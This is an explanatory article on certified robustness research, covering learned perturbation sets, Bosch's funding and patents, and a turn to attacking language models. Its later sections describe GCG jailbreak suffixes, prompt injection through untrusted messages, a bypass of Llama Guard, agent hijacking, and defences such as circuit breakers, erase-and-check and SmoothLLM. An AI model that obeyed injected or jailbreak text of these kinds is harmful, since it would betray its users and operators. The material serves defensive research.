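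| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On attacks within the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

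(The text of the paper compares the 66% at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on corrupted images, but the latter figure belongs to radius 10.2.)

The attack columns favour the last two methods, because the same generator produced their training data and the test attacks. The results on real corruptions do not depend on the generator. On those, training with the learned set gave higher accuracy than training directly on the corrupted images, even for the three new kinds of corruption, and it barely reduced accuracy on clean images.

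The other experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Compared with training on the photographs themselves, adversarial training within the learned set raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% under attacks at the full radius of 17, but lowered it from 45.2% to 41.7% under ordinary changes of lighting. Attacks at the full radius began to cast dark shadows over the objects, so some of the errors may be unavoidable for any classifier.

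### What a latent-space certificate proves

Randomized smoothing also works on latent codes. The smoothed classifier repeatedly adds Gaussian noise to the code, generates the corresponding altered image and classifies it, then takes a majority vote. Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a radius within which no change to the code can alter the result of the vote.

On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the best classifier had certificates for 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9, which according to Wong and Kolter covers most cases of defocus blur and JPEG compression. At radius 10.2 it had none, because a certificate would have required all 10,000 votes to agree. In the lighting experiment, 12.4% of pixels had the correct label and a certificate at radius 7.35, which contains the codes of half the real lighting changes.

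These certificates prove less than the usual ones. They cover only images that the generator can produce, and the generator reproduces real corruptions closely but not exactly and may miss types of change absent from its training pairs. The theorem also covers only votes that start from the original image, whichever code the attacker picks. A deployed system receives only the altered image, so it would have to start the vote from that image, and the theorem does not guarantee that the two votes agree.

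Formal verification avoids this second problem. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses Wong and Kolter's learned sets and treats the generator and classifier as one network that takes the latent code as input. A verifier can then try to prove that the classifier correctly classifies every image the generator produces from a ball of codes. The proof doesn't involve a vote, so it applies directly to the altered images that the classifier would receive. It still depends on how well the generator represents reality. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same approach.

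The verification competition VNN-COMP adopted such problems as a benchmark, described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The benchmark uses MNIST digits and one kind of change, a shear that slants the digit, so its problems are far simpler than those involving fog or changing light.

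### Attacks outside the training set

None of these constructions covers everything an attacker might do, so it matters whether the robustness extends to other attacks. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight attacks outside the three norm balls, including stickers, artificial snow and elastic distortion. Training on several norms helped, but accuracy against all eight attacks together was still very low. The best network trained on a single norm kept 8.6% accuracy, compared with 12.9% for MSD and 15.9% for E-AT, which train on several.

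*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) directly targets unforeseen attacks. It limits how different two images may look, estimating the difference from a neural network's internal activations, weighted to match human judgements. The method needs no pairs of original and altered images. In Croce and Hein's test, a network trained this way scored 8.0%, although its design differed from that of the others.

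A network can also be trained on new attacks as they become known. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts with a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, which had 51.4% accuracy against them but 14.9% against attacks that distort the image spatially. Adding a penalty during the initial training raised accuracy against spatial attacks to 34.8%, before the network had seen any, and lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 83.2%. Further training on both kinds of attack then brought accuracy against the two together to about 42%.

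*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) counts the work of Maini and colleagues among the methods that train on several threats, and concludes that the gains from all of them remain limited.

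## Bosch as sponsor and partner

Kolter's group developed many of these methods with support from Bosch, which makes car parts, industrial technology, consumer goods and building technology. Bosch paid for research, its employees co-wrote papers, and Kolter worked for the company while running his university group. The partnership also produced patents and a study of fuel injection in engines. There is no public evidence that any product has used a certified network from this research.

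### The 2018 agreement

Bosch and Carnegie Mellon jointly announced their agreement on June 27, 2018, in *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018), which the university published. The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, founded in early 2017, already had sites in Germany, California and India, and was adding a laboratory in Pittsburgh. Bosch promised more than $8 million for research at Carnegie Mellon through 2023 and planned a team of up to 20 AI specialists in Pittsburgh by the end of 2019. The announcement does not include a funding figure for work on adversarial robustness.

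Kolter, then an assistant professor, became Bosch's chief scientist of AI research and kept his faculty post. He was to direct the Bosch-funded projects at the university and contribute to the company's own research. In a biography titled *Zico Kolter*, he called the university job full-time and wrote that the Bosch center "generously provides funding for much of the research in my group".

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *A Deeper Commitment to Carnegie Bosch Institute*, Bosch and the university had run a joint institute since 1990, and a second professor, Anthony Rowe, became a chief scientist for spatial computing at Bosch in 2021.

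### Money and people in the papers

The work on proofs seems to have started with public money. In their first paper, Wong and Kolter credited a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and listed only Carnegie Mellon as their employer. They also thanked Frank Schmidt of Bosch for comments on a draft.

Wong and colleagues' scaling paper came out in May 2018, a month before the announcement. Its co-authors Schmidt and Metzen worked at Bosch's AI center in Renningen, near Stuttgart, so the joint research was under way before the agreement became public. In the smoothing paper, Cohen and colleagues stated that a grant from the Bosch center supported Jeremy Cohen. Kolter listed both affiliations in each paper.

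Several papers name no funder. The scaling paper and the later papers on Wasserstein attacks and learned perturbation sets have no acknowledgements section, so the lack of a credit does not rule out Bosch funding.

Wong's doctoral thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (2020), fills part of this gap. Wong listed a Bosch contract, a private fellowship and awards from five US government bodies, including DARPA. The award number he listed under the Office of Naval Research matches the one the first paper gives for the DARPA Young Faculty Award, so the two entries probably refer to the same grant. The thesis covers the convex relaxation, fast adversarial training, robust overfitting, Wasserstein attacks and training against several norms, but Wong did not say which funder paid for which part.

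Wong also interned at Bosch, according to his profile from the Siebel Scholars fellowship programme, and in his thesis he thanked Schmidt for guiding him there.

### Patents

The partners also patented some of the methods. The European Patent Office's record *Method, apparatus and computer program for generating robust automated learning systems* (2019) describes a way to train and test a network, and to detect adversarial examples, by passing information backwards through a second network. The second network closely resembles Wong and Kolter's dual network. The earliest application dates from May 30, 2018, and others followed in eight countries and at the European office. The United States granted two patents from this family, in 2022 and 2023. Patent Leaderboard's *Jan Hendrik Metzen* lists Kolter, Wong, Schmidt and Metzen as the inventors of the second. The European search report cites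 Wong and Kolter's own 2017 paper as relevant earlier work.

Bosch and Carnegie Mellon jointly own a US patent, granted in March 2025, on certifying a smoothed classifier. Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter (2025), in *Device and method to improve the robustness against 'adversarial examples'*, describe a robustness value calculated from the same quantities as the certified radius in the smoothing paper. The first application dates from February 4, 2019, the month the paper appeared.

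Bosch alone owns a third patent, *System and method with a robust deep generative model* (Condessa and Kolter, 2023). It covers a generative model that receives sensor data and the radius of a norm ball of permitted perturbations.

### What Bosch wanted

In the 2018 announcement, Christoph Peylo, then head of the Bosch center, said its mission was to develop "safe, robust and secure AI for Bosch products and services". Bosch also wanted access to trained specialists, because it saw a widening gap between industry's need for them and the number available.

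Bosch's research page *Deep Learning* describes deep learning as essential for automated driving and robotics but "often brittle in real-world deployments", and raises the question of how to validate a perception network for safety-critical use. It groups attackers with unusual weather and rare objects on the road as concerns, and lists certification methods among the remedies Bosch is working on.

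A certificate covers every change in the perturbation set, whether an attacker, a worn part or electrical noise causes it. This helps explain why proofs about adversarial examples would interest a company whose sensors may never face an attacker.

### A virtual sensor for fuel injection

The clearest industrial application is a virtual sensor for fuel injection, a program that uses the readings of other sensors to estimate how much fuel enters an engine. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network for this task and proved limits on its error. Four of the five authors, including Kolter, had Bosch affiliations.

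The network receives a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, and returns the amount of fuel injected during that interval. It has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, to be small enough for an engine controller. The researchers used 20,000 measurements for training and 1,000 for testing, with all quantities rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The perturbation set was based on noise observed in the sensors. Each reading in the series could change by up to 1%, and the reading from the second sensor by up to 0.1%. The set is like an ℓ∞ ball with a different limit for each sensor.

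The earlier method had to be adapted, because this network returns an amount instead of a class. Wong and colleagues used the dual bound to obtain a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on everything the network could return within the perturbation set. If the true amount is y, then

worst-case squared error ≤ max( (ℓ − y)², (u − y)² )

For example, if the true amount y is 0.50 and the output provably stays between 0.46 and 0.56, the error is at most 0.06, or 12% of y. Training minimized the average bound on the squared error.

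There were so few units that the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues could also find the exact worst case. It took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test measurements. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true amount.

| Training | No added noise | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
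| On randomly noisy data | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| On the bound | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| On the bound, for large amounts only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Training on the bound cut the worst-case error by almost two-thirds and made the dual bound nearly exact, but it raised the error without noise by about four percentage points. The provably robust network was also less accurate than the standard one under random noise. Its advantage is the guarantee, which also covers errors more harmful than random noise, such as a sensor that reads up to 1% too high throughout.

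The last row of the table is a compromise. Accuracy usually matters more for large injections, so the researchers minimized

0.8 · (ordinary loss on all the data) + 0.2 · (bound on the loss for amounts from 0.6 to 1)

In that range, the resulting network had an average error of about 3% without noise and a guaranteed average of at most 10.69% with it, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for the standard network. This seems the more practical result, since accuracy without noise is only slightly lower. For the smallest injections, however, the average worst-case error was still 107%.

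The 10.69% is an average of the worst-case relative errors for the individual test measurements, although the abstract describes it as a limit on the relative error. For amounts between 0.6 and 0.8, the average was 11.97%, so some measurements must have worst-case errors above 10.69%. A specification that has to hold for every injection would need the largest error, which Wong and colleagues did not report. Even without added noise, a few estimates in the upper range fell outside the margins the researchers considered allowable.

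The experiments used recorded data, and Wong and colleagues did not report a test in a running engine. Wong wrote in his thesis that the provable methods "have been used to learn virtual sensors for fuel injection in vehicles", but he was citing this study. Bosch lists the paper among its research publications but does not describe it as part of a product. Nothing public indicates that the company used the method, though it could have done so privately.

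### How much the sponsorship mattered

Kolter's group published its methods and released code for the convex relaxation and for smoothing. This allowed other researchers to check the group's claims, as Tjeng and colleagues did for the relaxation and Mangal and colleagues did for the cascades.

The fuel injection study is less open. Wong and colleagues used the public code for the dual bound, but they identified the inputs only as a "first" and a "second" sensor and gave no physical units, so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

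Anyone can read the papers and inspect the code, but a company that wants to sell a product using a patented method may need a licence from Bosch, the university or both. The practical effect depends on what each patent claims and whether its owners enforce it.

It is harder to judge whether Bosch influenced the choice of problems. Bosch employed Kolter and also funded research he directed at the university, so he had a reason to favour topics useful to the company even if nobody there asked him to. The fuel injection study and the patents show that some of the work served Bosch's interests. But there is no public record of Bosch choosing a topic for the group or holding back a paper.

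The order of events suggests that Bosch joined a programme that already suited it. Wong and Kolter began the work on proofs with DARPA money, and the tasks they set at the end of their first paper shaped much of the later research. Most of the later experiments used public image datasets instead of Bosch data. Bosch's money probably affected the amount of research the group could do more than its direction. This is an inference, because the announcement gives only a total and the papers give no amounts.

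Bosch also gained publicity. When a paper Kolter co-wrote won an award at NeurIPS 2019, Bosch issued a press release that identified him by his company title.

### The relationship after 2023

The $8 million commitment ran through 2023, and neither side appears to have announced a successor. In 2022, Bosch gave another $3 million to the Carnegie Bosch Institute for research in areas such as AI and cybersecurity. The institute had funded 12 projects at the university since 2019, and its new president, Christopher Martin, also oversaw the operations of Bosch's AI center in Pittsburgh.

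Bosch's own staff have continued to work on certified robustness. Metzen reports in *Jan Hendrik Metzen* that he and his colleagues developed image classifiers with certificates against patch attacks, which alter one limited area of the picture.

Kolter still has a role at Bosch. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Zico Kolter* describes him as a Chief Expert at Robert Bosch, LLC, and head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. The foundation funds his current research on why attacks on one language model also work on others.

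## Why some of these researchers turned to attacking language models

In July 2023, Kolter and five co-authors released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Language models are neural networks that produce text, like those behind ChatGPT, and aligned ones have been further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers automatically generated text that, when added to a request, often made a model answer what it would normally refuse. The attack worked even on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. Metz (2023) reported it in the *New York Times* on the day the paper came out.

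Most of the people who wrote the earlier papers on proving models safe had no part in the attack, so the attack doesn't show that a single group gave up on proofs and began breaking models.

### Who wrote the attack

Kolter co-wrote all nine of the main papers from 2017 to 2020. The attack's other authors (Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and Matt Fredrikson) wrote none of them. Wong co-wrote seven of the nine but is not an author of the attack, and neither are Cohen, Rosenfeld or Rice.

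Several of Kolter's new co-authors had a background in robustness. Carlini had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers, and in 2022 he worked with Kolter on smoothing with diffusion denoisers. Fredrikson led the Carnegie Mellon group that developed Lipschitz-bounded networks, and Zou and Wang had worked with him on LiResNet. Wang also co-wrote the paper that proved the cascades' certificates invalid. Of the attack's six authors, all but Nasr and Carlini had therefore worked on certification at Carnegie Mellon, though only Kolter came from the group behind the nine papers.

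### Where the earlier authors went

| Researcher | Papers among the nine | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | 9 | Attacks on language models and defences for them; optimization |
| Eric Wong | 7 | Attacks on generative models and defences for them; certified explanations |
| Leslie Rice | 2 | Smoothing with diffusion denoisers (2022) |
| Jeremy Cohen | 1 | How training algorithms behave |
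| Elan Rosenfeld | 1 | Changes in data between training and use; how networks learn |
| Jan Hendrik Metzen | 1 | Certified defences against patch attacks, at Bosch |

Wong turned to generative models before Kolter published the attack. He left Carnegie Mellon in 2020 for a postdoctoral position with Mądry at MIT and became an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania in 2022 (Wong, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). In February 2023, he and three colleagues there released a method for finding prompts that make image and text generators behave in a chosen way (Maus, Chao and colleagues, 2023, *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*). He later helped develop a method for jailbreaking chatbots (getting them to break their own rules), a benchmark for such attacks, and a defence called SmoothLLM.

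Wong kept working on proofs. In 2022 he published a verification method with Kolter and a certified defence against patch attacks with Mądry's group. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation gave him $675,000 for work on certified explanations, which are explanations of a model's decisions that come with guarantees.

Cohen turned to optimization well before the chatbots arrived. The bibliography dblp lists a 2021 paper he wrote with Kolter and others on how gradient descent behaves in neural networks, and the two were still publishing on optimization together in 2025. Cohen joined the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute in August 2024 to continue this work, according to the foundation's *Jeremy Cohen, Ph.D*. Rosenfeld does study language models, but the 2026 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Rosenfeld, Elan* is about how they learn during training rather than how to attack them.

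Kolter and, separately, Wong turned to attacking language models. Saying that the group turned is misleading about the others, and it leaves out Fredrikson, who took up these attacks and still works on certified image classifiers.

### What they said about their reasons

Kolter (2023) said in a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that he had thought he was done with adversarial attacks, but "just when you think you're out, they pull you back in". He then asked whether the new attacks mattered. His demonstration had made ChatGPT explain how to hotwire a car, but he admitted that such instructions are easy to find online and that these might not even work, so a misbehaving chatbot was not a serious problem in itself.

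Kolter was concerned about language models inside larger systems. If a company uses a model to summarize messages from strangers, for example, the model receives the company's instructions and the messages as one stream of text. A stranger can therefore include instructions in a message, and the model may follow them. Researchers call this prompt injection. Kolter compared it to running untrusted code, because any text a language model reads can affect what it does next. The damage depends on what the system can do, such as reveal a password.

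He also gave the example of Llama Guard, Meta's language model for judging whether content is safe. On the day Meta released it, Kolter's team got it to approve a request for bomb-making instructions.

Fredrikson had made a similar case in July. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, he said that the direct harm from a chatbot's offensive or dangerous answers "may not be especially severe". He worried that attackers would hijack autonomous systems that work without human supervision. He also saw the attack as a step towards defence, since many defences for image classifiers build directly on attacks on those classifiers. The team came to attack commercial chatbots partly by accident. They had been working on an open model from Meta when Wang decided to try the result on ChatGPT.

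Wong explained his interest in a 2023 keynote, *Adversarial Prompting: Return of the Adversarial Example*. One slide, headed "Core Research: Saturated?", cites a leaderboard of robust image classifiers, and the following slides describe new kinds of model, new uses for them and the "real consequences" of bad prompts. He was already worried about deployed systems around the time he arrived at the University of Pennsylvania, when he said in the university's *In the Spotlight Eric Wong and Developing Debuggable AI Systems* that it was "only a matter of time" before one caused a catastrophic accident. His later fellowship profile from Schmidt Sciences lists harms already happening, including extortion and harassment with the help of generative AI.

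### Had certificates stalled?

Kolter told an audience in 2023 that ten years of work on adversarial examples in computer vision had produced little progress. He meant that every defence made models so much worse at their ordinary task that nobody would use it. The results for certified networks fit this description, since even the MTL-IBP networks of 2026 misclassify far more unaltered images than ordinary networks do.

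But Kolter was talking about defences in general, and neither he nor Wong has said on record that he changed subject because certificates had stopped improving. That link is an inference, and certificates for large models had only partly stalled. Smoothing made one of its biggest advances in 2022, when Carlini, Kolter and their colleagues added diffusion denoisers. Progress was much slower for ℓ∞ perturbations and for exact verification.

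Kolter's joke about being pulled back in suggests that he had already stopped, or meant to stop, before he became interested in language models. If so, disappointment with the old problem may explain why he was ready to leave it, but not why he returned to adversarial attacks.

Language models were no easier to defend. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, agree in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that progress had been slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations, and argue that the move to language models made matters worse.

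### Had attacks on images harmed anyone?

*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues' later summary of their attack paper, gives a version of this reason. Researchers had studied adversarial examples for at least ten years, it says, but people did not see them as a serious obstacle to using AI because few machine-learning models ran "in the wild" in settings where users could directly choose the inputs.

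The reason the researchers gave concerns where models were in use. They did not cite the separate problem that norm balls were an unrealistic threat model, though they knew it well. Kolter's group had already responded to that problem with Wasserstein balls and learned sets while still working on images. Image attacks also existed in practice, and Wong's slides show examples on physical objects from 2016 to 2020.

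The lack of victims cannot explain the timing either, because it was the same in 2018 as in 2022, and the group worked on image classifiers throughout.

### Did their skills carry over?

Wong's slides define an adversarial prompt almost exactly as Mądry and colleagues had defined the attacker's side of their formula for images:

maximize ℓ(f(p′)) over all prompts p′ in B(p)

Here f is the model, B(p) is the set of prompts the threat model allows for the original prompt p, and ℓ measures how well the output serves the attacker's goal. For an image classifier, B would be a norm ball and ℓ the classifier's loss. Both settings raise the same questions of what the attacker may change, what the attacker wants and how to search for the worst case.

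Much of the mathematics does not carry over to language models, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Wong counted about 40,000 possible values for each token (a word or part of a word), so even a short prompt has far too many versions to try one by one. Many commercial models also return only their answers, so an outsider cannot compute gradients. Defenders can no longer fall back on retraining because, as Wong noted, the models are closed or too large.

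Carnegie Mellon University described the methods behind the 2023 attack as similar to those used on image classifiers, and in a 2026 interview Fredrikson called the search for inputs that break a model "an optimization problem". This similarity may have led the researchers to choose language models, but that is an inference. Cohen and Rosenfeld knew the same methods and went on to other subjects, which is evidence that the similarity was not enough by itself.

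### Did language models raise the stakes?

The reason the researchers give most directly is the public's wide use of language models, which also best fits the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Zou and colleagues wrote that "all of this changed" once millions of people could send whatever they liked to a single model. Developers had also added safeguards, which gave attackers a specific target. These models used the same kinds of architecture that researchers already knew to be vulnerable.

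Wong may have begun this work before ChatGPT became popular, since his first paper on prompts appeared within three months of the chatbot's release and also covered image generators. But the reasons he gave in his keynote are close to Kolter's, and developers soon used his results. According to Wong, Meta used his group's jailbreaking method while developing Llama 3, and Google tested Gemini models with the benchmark.

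In 2023, Kolter and Fredrikson both played down the harm that chatbots could do at the time and pointed to future risks from the systems people were starting to build around them. They have a commercial interest in this argument because they co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems and sells safeguards for them. Fredrikson is its chief executive. The company published the summary by Zou and colleagues, and it lists the robust-overfitting paper by Rice and colleagues among its own research.

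Funding for language model research probably did not prompt the move to attacking these models. The grants that Wong lists for this work date from 2024 and 2025, after Kolter presented the attack in July 2023. Kolter still used his Bosch title for that talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, which he gave at a workshop that Wong helped organize.

### Defences after the attack

Kolter and Fredrikson soon returned to defence. With Zou, Maksym Andriushchenko and others, they introduced a method called circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Andriushchenko had previously studied catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers.

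Ordinary safety training teaches a model to recognize harmful requests and refuse them. An attack can succeed by preventing the refusal, because the model still has the knowledge to answer. Kolter had complained in 2023 that this training only "plastered over" such knowledge. Circuit breakers act on the internal activations from which a model produces its text, and training pursues two goals:

- On harmful text, the activations should point in a different direction from those of the original model. Training lowers the cosine of the angle between the two, so that a harmful answer breaks down even if the model has begun to write it.
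- On harmless text, the activations should stay close to the original ones, so that the model remains useful.

The method cut the success rate of the 2023 attack from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral-7B. A trade-off between robustness and usefulness remained. When the researchers left examples of normal refusals out of the material meant to preserve the model's behaviour, the model became more robust but less capable.

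A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the defended models after a few simple changes to an existing attack. The attack alters the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it requires access to the weights, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to more realistic threats. The result still undermines the original claim of robustness to that kind of attack. Schwinn placed the original evaluation in a long series of overoptimistic ones that began with image classifiers.

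By 2025, Kolter sounded more hopeful. In the abstract of his ICLR conference talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (Kolter, 2025), he wrote that several lines of work were "making progress". He named robustness to jailbreaks, safety measures during a model's initial training, and ways to prevent others from copying a model by training on its outputs. By then he was on OpenAI's board and chaired its safety and security committee.

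He also began a project on why attacks transfer between models, announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. If attacks did not transfer, keeping a model's weights secret would give it some protection. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same effect in image classifiers in 2013, but its cause in language models was unclear. Kolter had suggested in 2023 that the models learn from much of the same text and pick up the same patterns, some of which help them predict words but mean nothing to people. He stressed that this was a hypothesis.

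### What Kolter considered unsolved in 2026

In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Kolter and Fredrikson, Kolter said that models had become better at resisting attacks, but only because developers trained them for it. Making a model larger improves most of its abilities, he said, but does little for its robustness. Fredrikson added that programmers know how to repair an ordinary software flaw once they find it, but nobody knows an equally clear way to fix a flaw in a model.

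They worried most about agents that operate a computer for their user. They had collected records of people using OpenClaw, one such agent, for many tasks, and their automated attacker found a way to break it in every case. Kolter said that protecting every tool such an agent might use was future work. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has since offered $300,000 in prizes for new ways to break leading models.

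One Gray Swan contest had more encouraging results. Attackers could try either to deceive people doing tasks in a web browser or to hijack AI agents doing the same tasks. Skilled attackers deceived people 60% to 70% of the time but found only a handful of ways to hijack the two or so most robust models. Fredrikson did not conclude that these models were safer than people, because some leading models still fell for tricks that no person would, such as an email claiming that everything was a simulation.

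Kolter put most of his hope in understanding what happens inside models, with AI agents running many of the experiments. He still thought proof was a good goal for these systems, but he compared it to bug-free software and said "we're probably not going to get there, at least not that soon".

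## Can a language model be certified?

Nobody has certified that a large language model will never give a harmful answer, but researchers have proved narrower properties. Some proofs cover a limited number of changes to a prompt, and the strongest concern the software around the model rather than the model itself.

### What a certificate needs

An image certificate requires a perturbation set, a correct output that should stay the same throughout the set, and a computable bound on the worst case. All three are harder to obtain for a language model.

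The number of changed characters or tokens in a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a request can be completely reworded and still mean the same thing. It is also unclear what the perturbation set should surround. A norm ball around a photograph of a cat makes sense because replacing the cat with a dog is not an attack. But a language model should withhold dangerous instructions however someone asks for them, so an attacker doesn't need to stay close to any particular text.

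The correct output is also uncertain. Test images have labels, but whether an answer is harmful is a judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model.

Language models are far too large for convex relaxation or branch and bound to compute the bound. Smoothing can handle large models, but it counts votes for a fixed list of classes, and a language model can word the same answer in countless ways. The two best-known early attempts therefore reduced the problem to a yes-or-no question about harm.

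### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request, as in the attack that Kolter and his co-authors had published two months earlier. Their defence, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, it works as follows:

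1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. Erase-and-check therefore rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter recognizes the original as harmful. Over any collection of harmful requests,

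detection rate under attack ≥ the filter's detection rate without an attack

so one can measure certified accuracy without running a single attack. The filter itself can be fragile. Adding 12 tokens was enough to reduce one filter's detection rate to zero when it checked only the full prompt, but the guarantee still holds for erase-and-check with that filter.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Harmful requests in the test data had about 16 tokens on average. The table covers the case where an attacker adds 20 more and the defence erases up to 20.

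| Attack | Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | 21 |
| Insertion | In one block, anywhere | 531 |
| Infusion | Anywhere, separately | About 55 billion |

For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to d for suffixes, n·d for a single inserted block and n^d for infusion.

Certified accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful requests when the filter was Llama 2, an open model from Meta. It was 100% on 120 requests when the filter was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. These figures apply to all three kinds of attack, but only if the attack adds no more tokens than the method can erase in a practical amount of time. With DistilBERT, checking a safe prompt took 0.3 seconds for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens. For infusion, it took 4.6 seconds with up to four tokens and 28 seconds with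 up to six.

Results on safe prompts matter too, because a filter that rejected everything would also have a certified accuracy of 100%. Against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the published examples are as harmless as a question about solar energy. Safe prompts that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

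The guarantee does not stop anyone from making a safe prompt look harmful, but Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to do this. Accepting this limit allows the defence to reject a prompt on a single detection. A majority vote over the same versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only attacks that add tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, the theorem does not guarantee that the filter will recognize the new wording.

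### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from a weakness of the 2023 attack. Its search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), produces suffixes that look like gibberish and are easy to break. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defence does not need to know where the suffix is:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a share q of the characters in each.
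2. Let the model answer every copy, and have a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote, counting a tie as "no jailbreak", and return an answer that agrees with the result.

The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Let α be the probability that a random copy defeats the attack. The defence then succeeds with probability

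Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over every t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Suppose a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 16. On average, nine of the changes fall in the suffix. If k = 8, α is about 78%, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack about 99% of the time.

Unlike the smoothing theorem for images, SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for attacks known to be fragile, so it does not cover an attacker who looks for a more robust prompt. The guarantee assumes that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of its suffix are changed. Taken literally, this assumption is false if another suffix of the same length also works and differs from the first in at least k places.

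In experiments, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write persuasive prompts in ordinary English, and only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM also made the models less useful. When it changed 5% of a prompt's characters, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

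Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one designed to beat the defence. They ran GCG against a differentiable imitation of SmoothLLM and found the resulting suffixes no stronger than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because the attack was optimized against a stand-in and GCG is only one kind of attack. Similar defences have since done badly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

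### Weaker assumptions

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the stability assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve was

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

They therefore proposed the weaker assumption that a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. The curve gives ε = 5% for k = 6.

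This describes the data better, but the value of ε comes from known attacks, so a new attack may exceed it. Averaging over many suffixes is also a problem, because an average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix works on one altered copy in 20, or that one suffix in 20 works on every copy. A vote would stop nearly all the suffixes in the first case, but in the second it would not stop the one that works on every copy.

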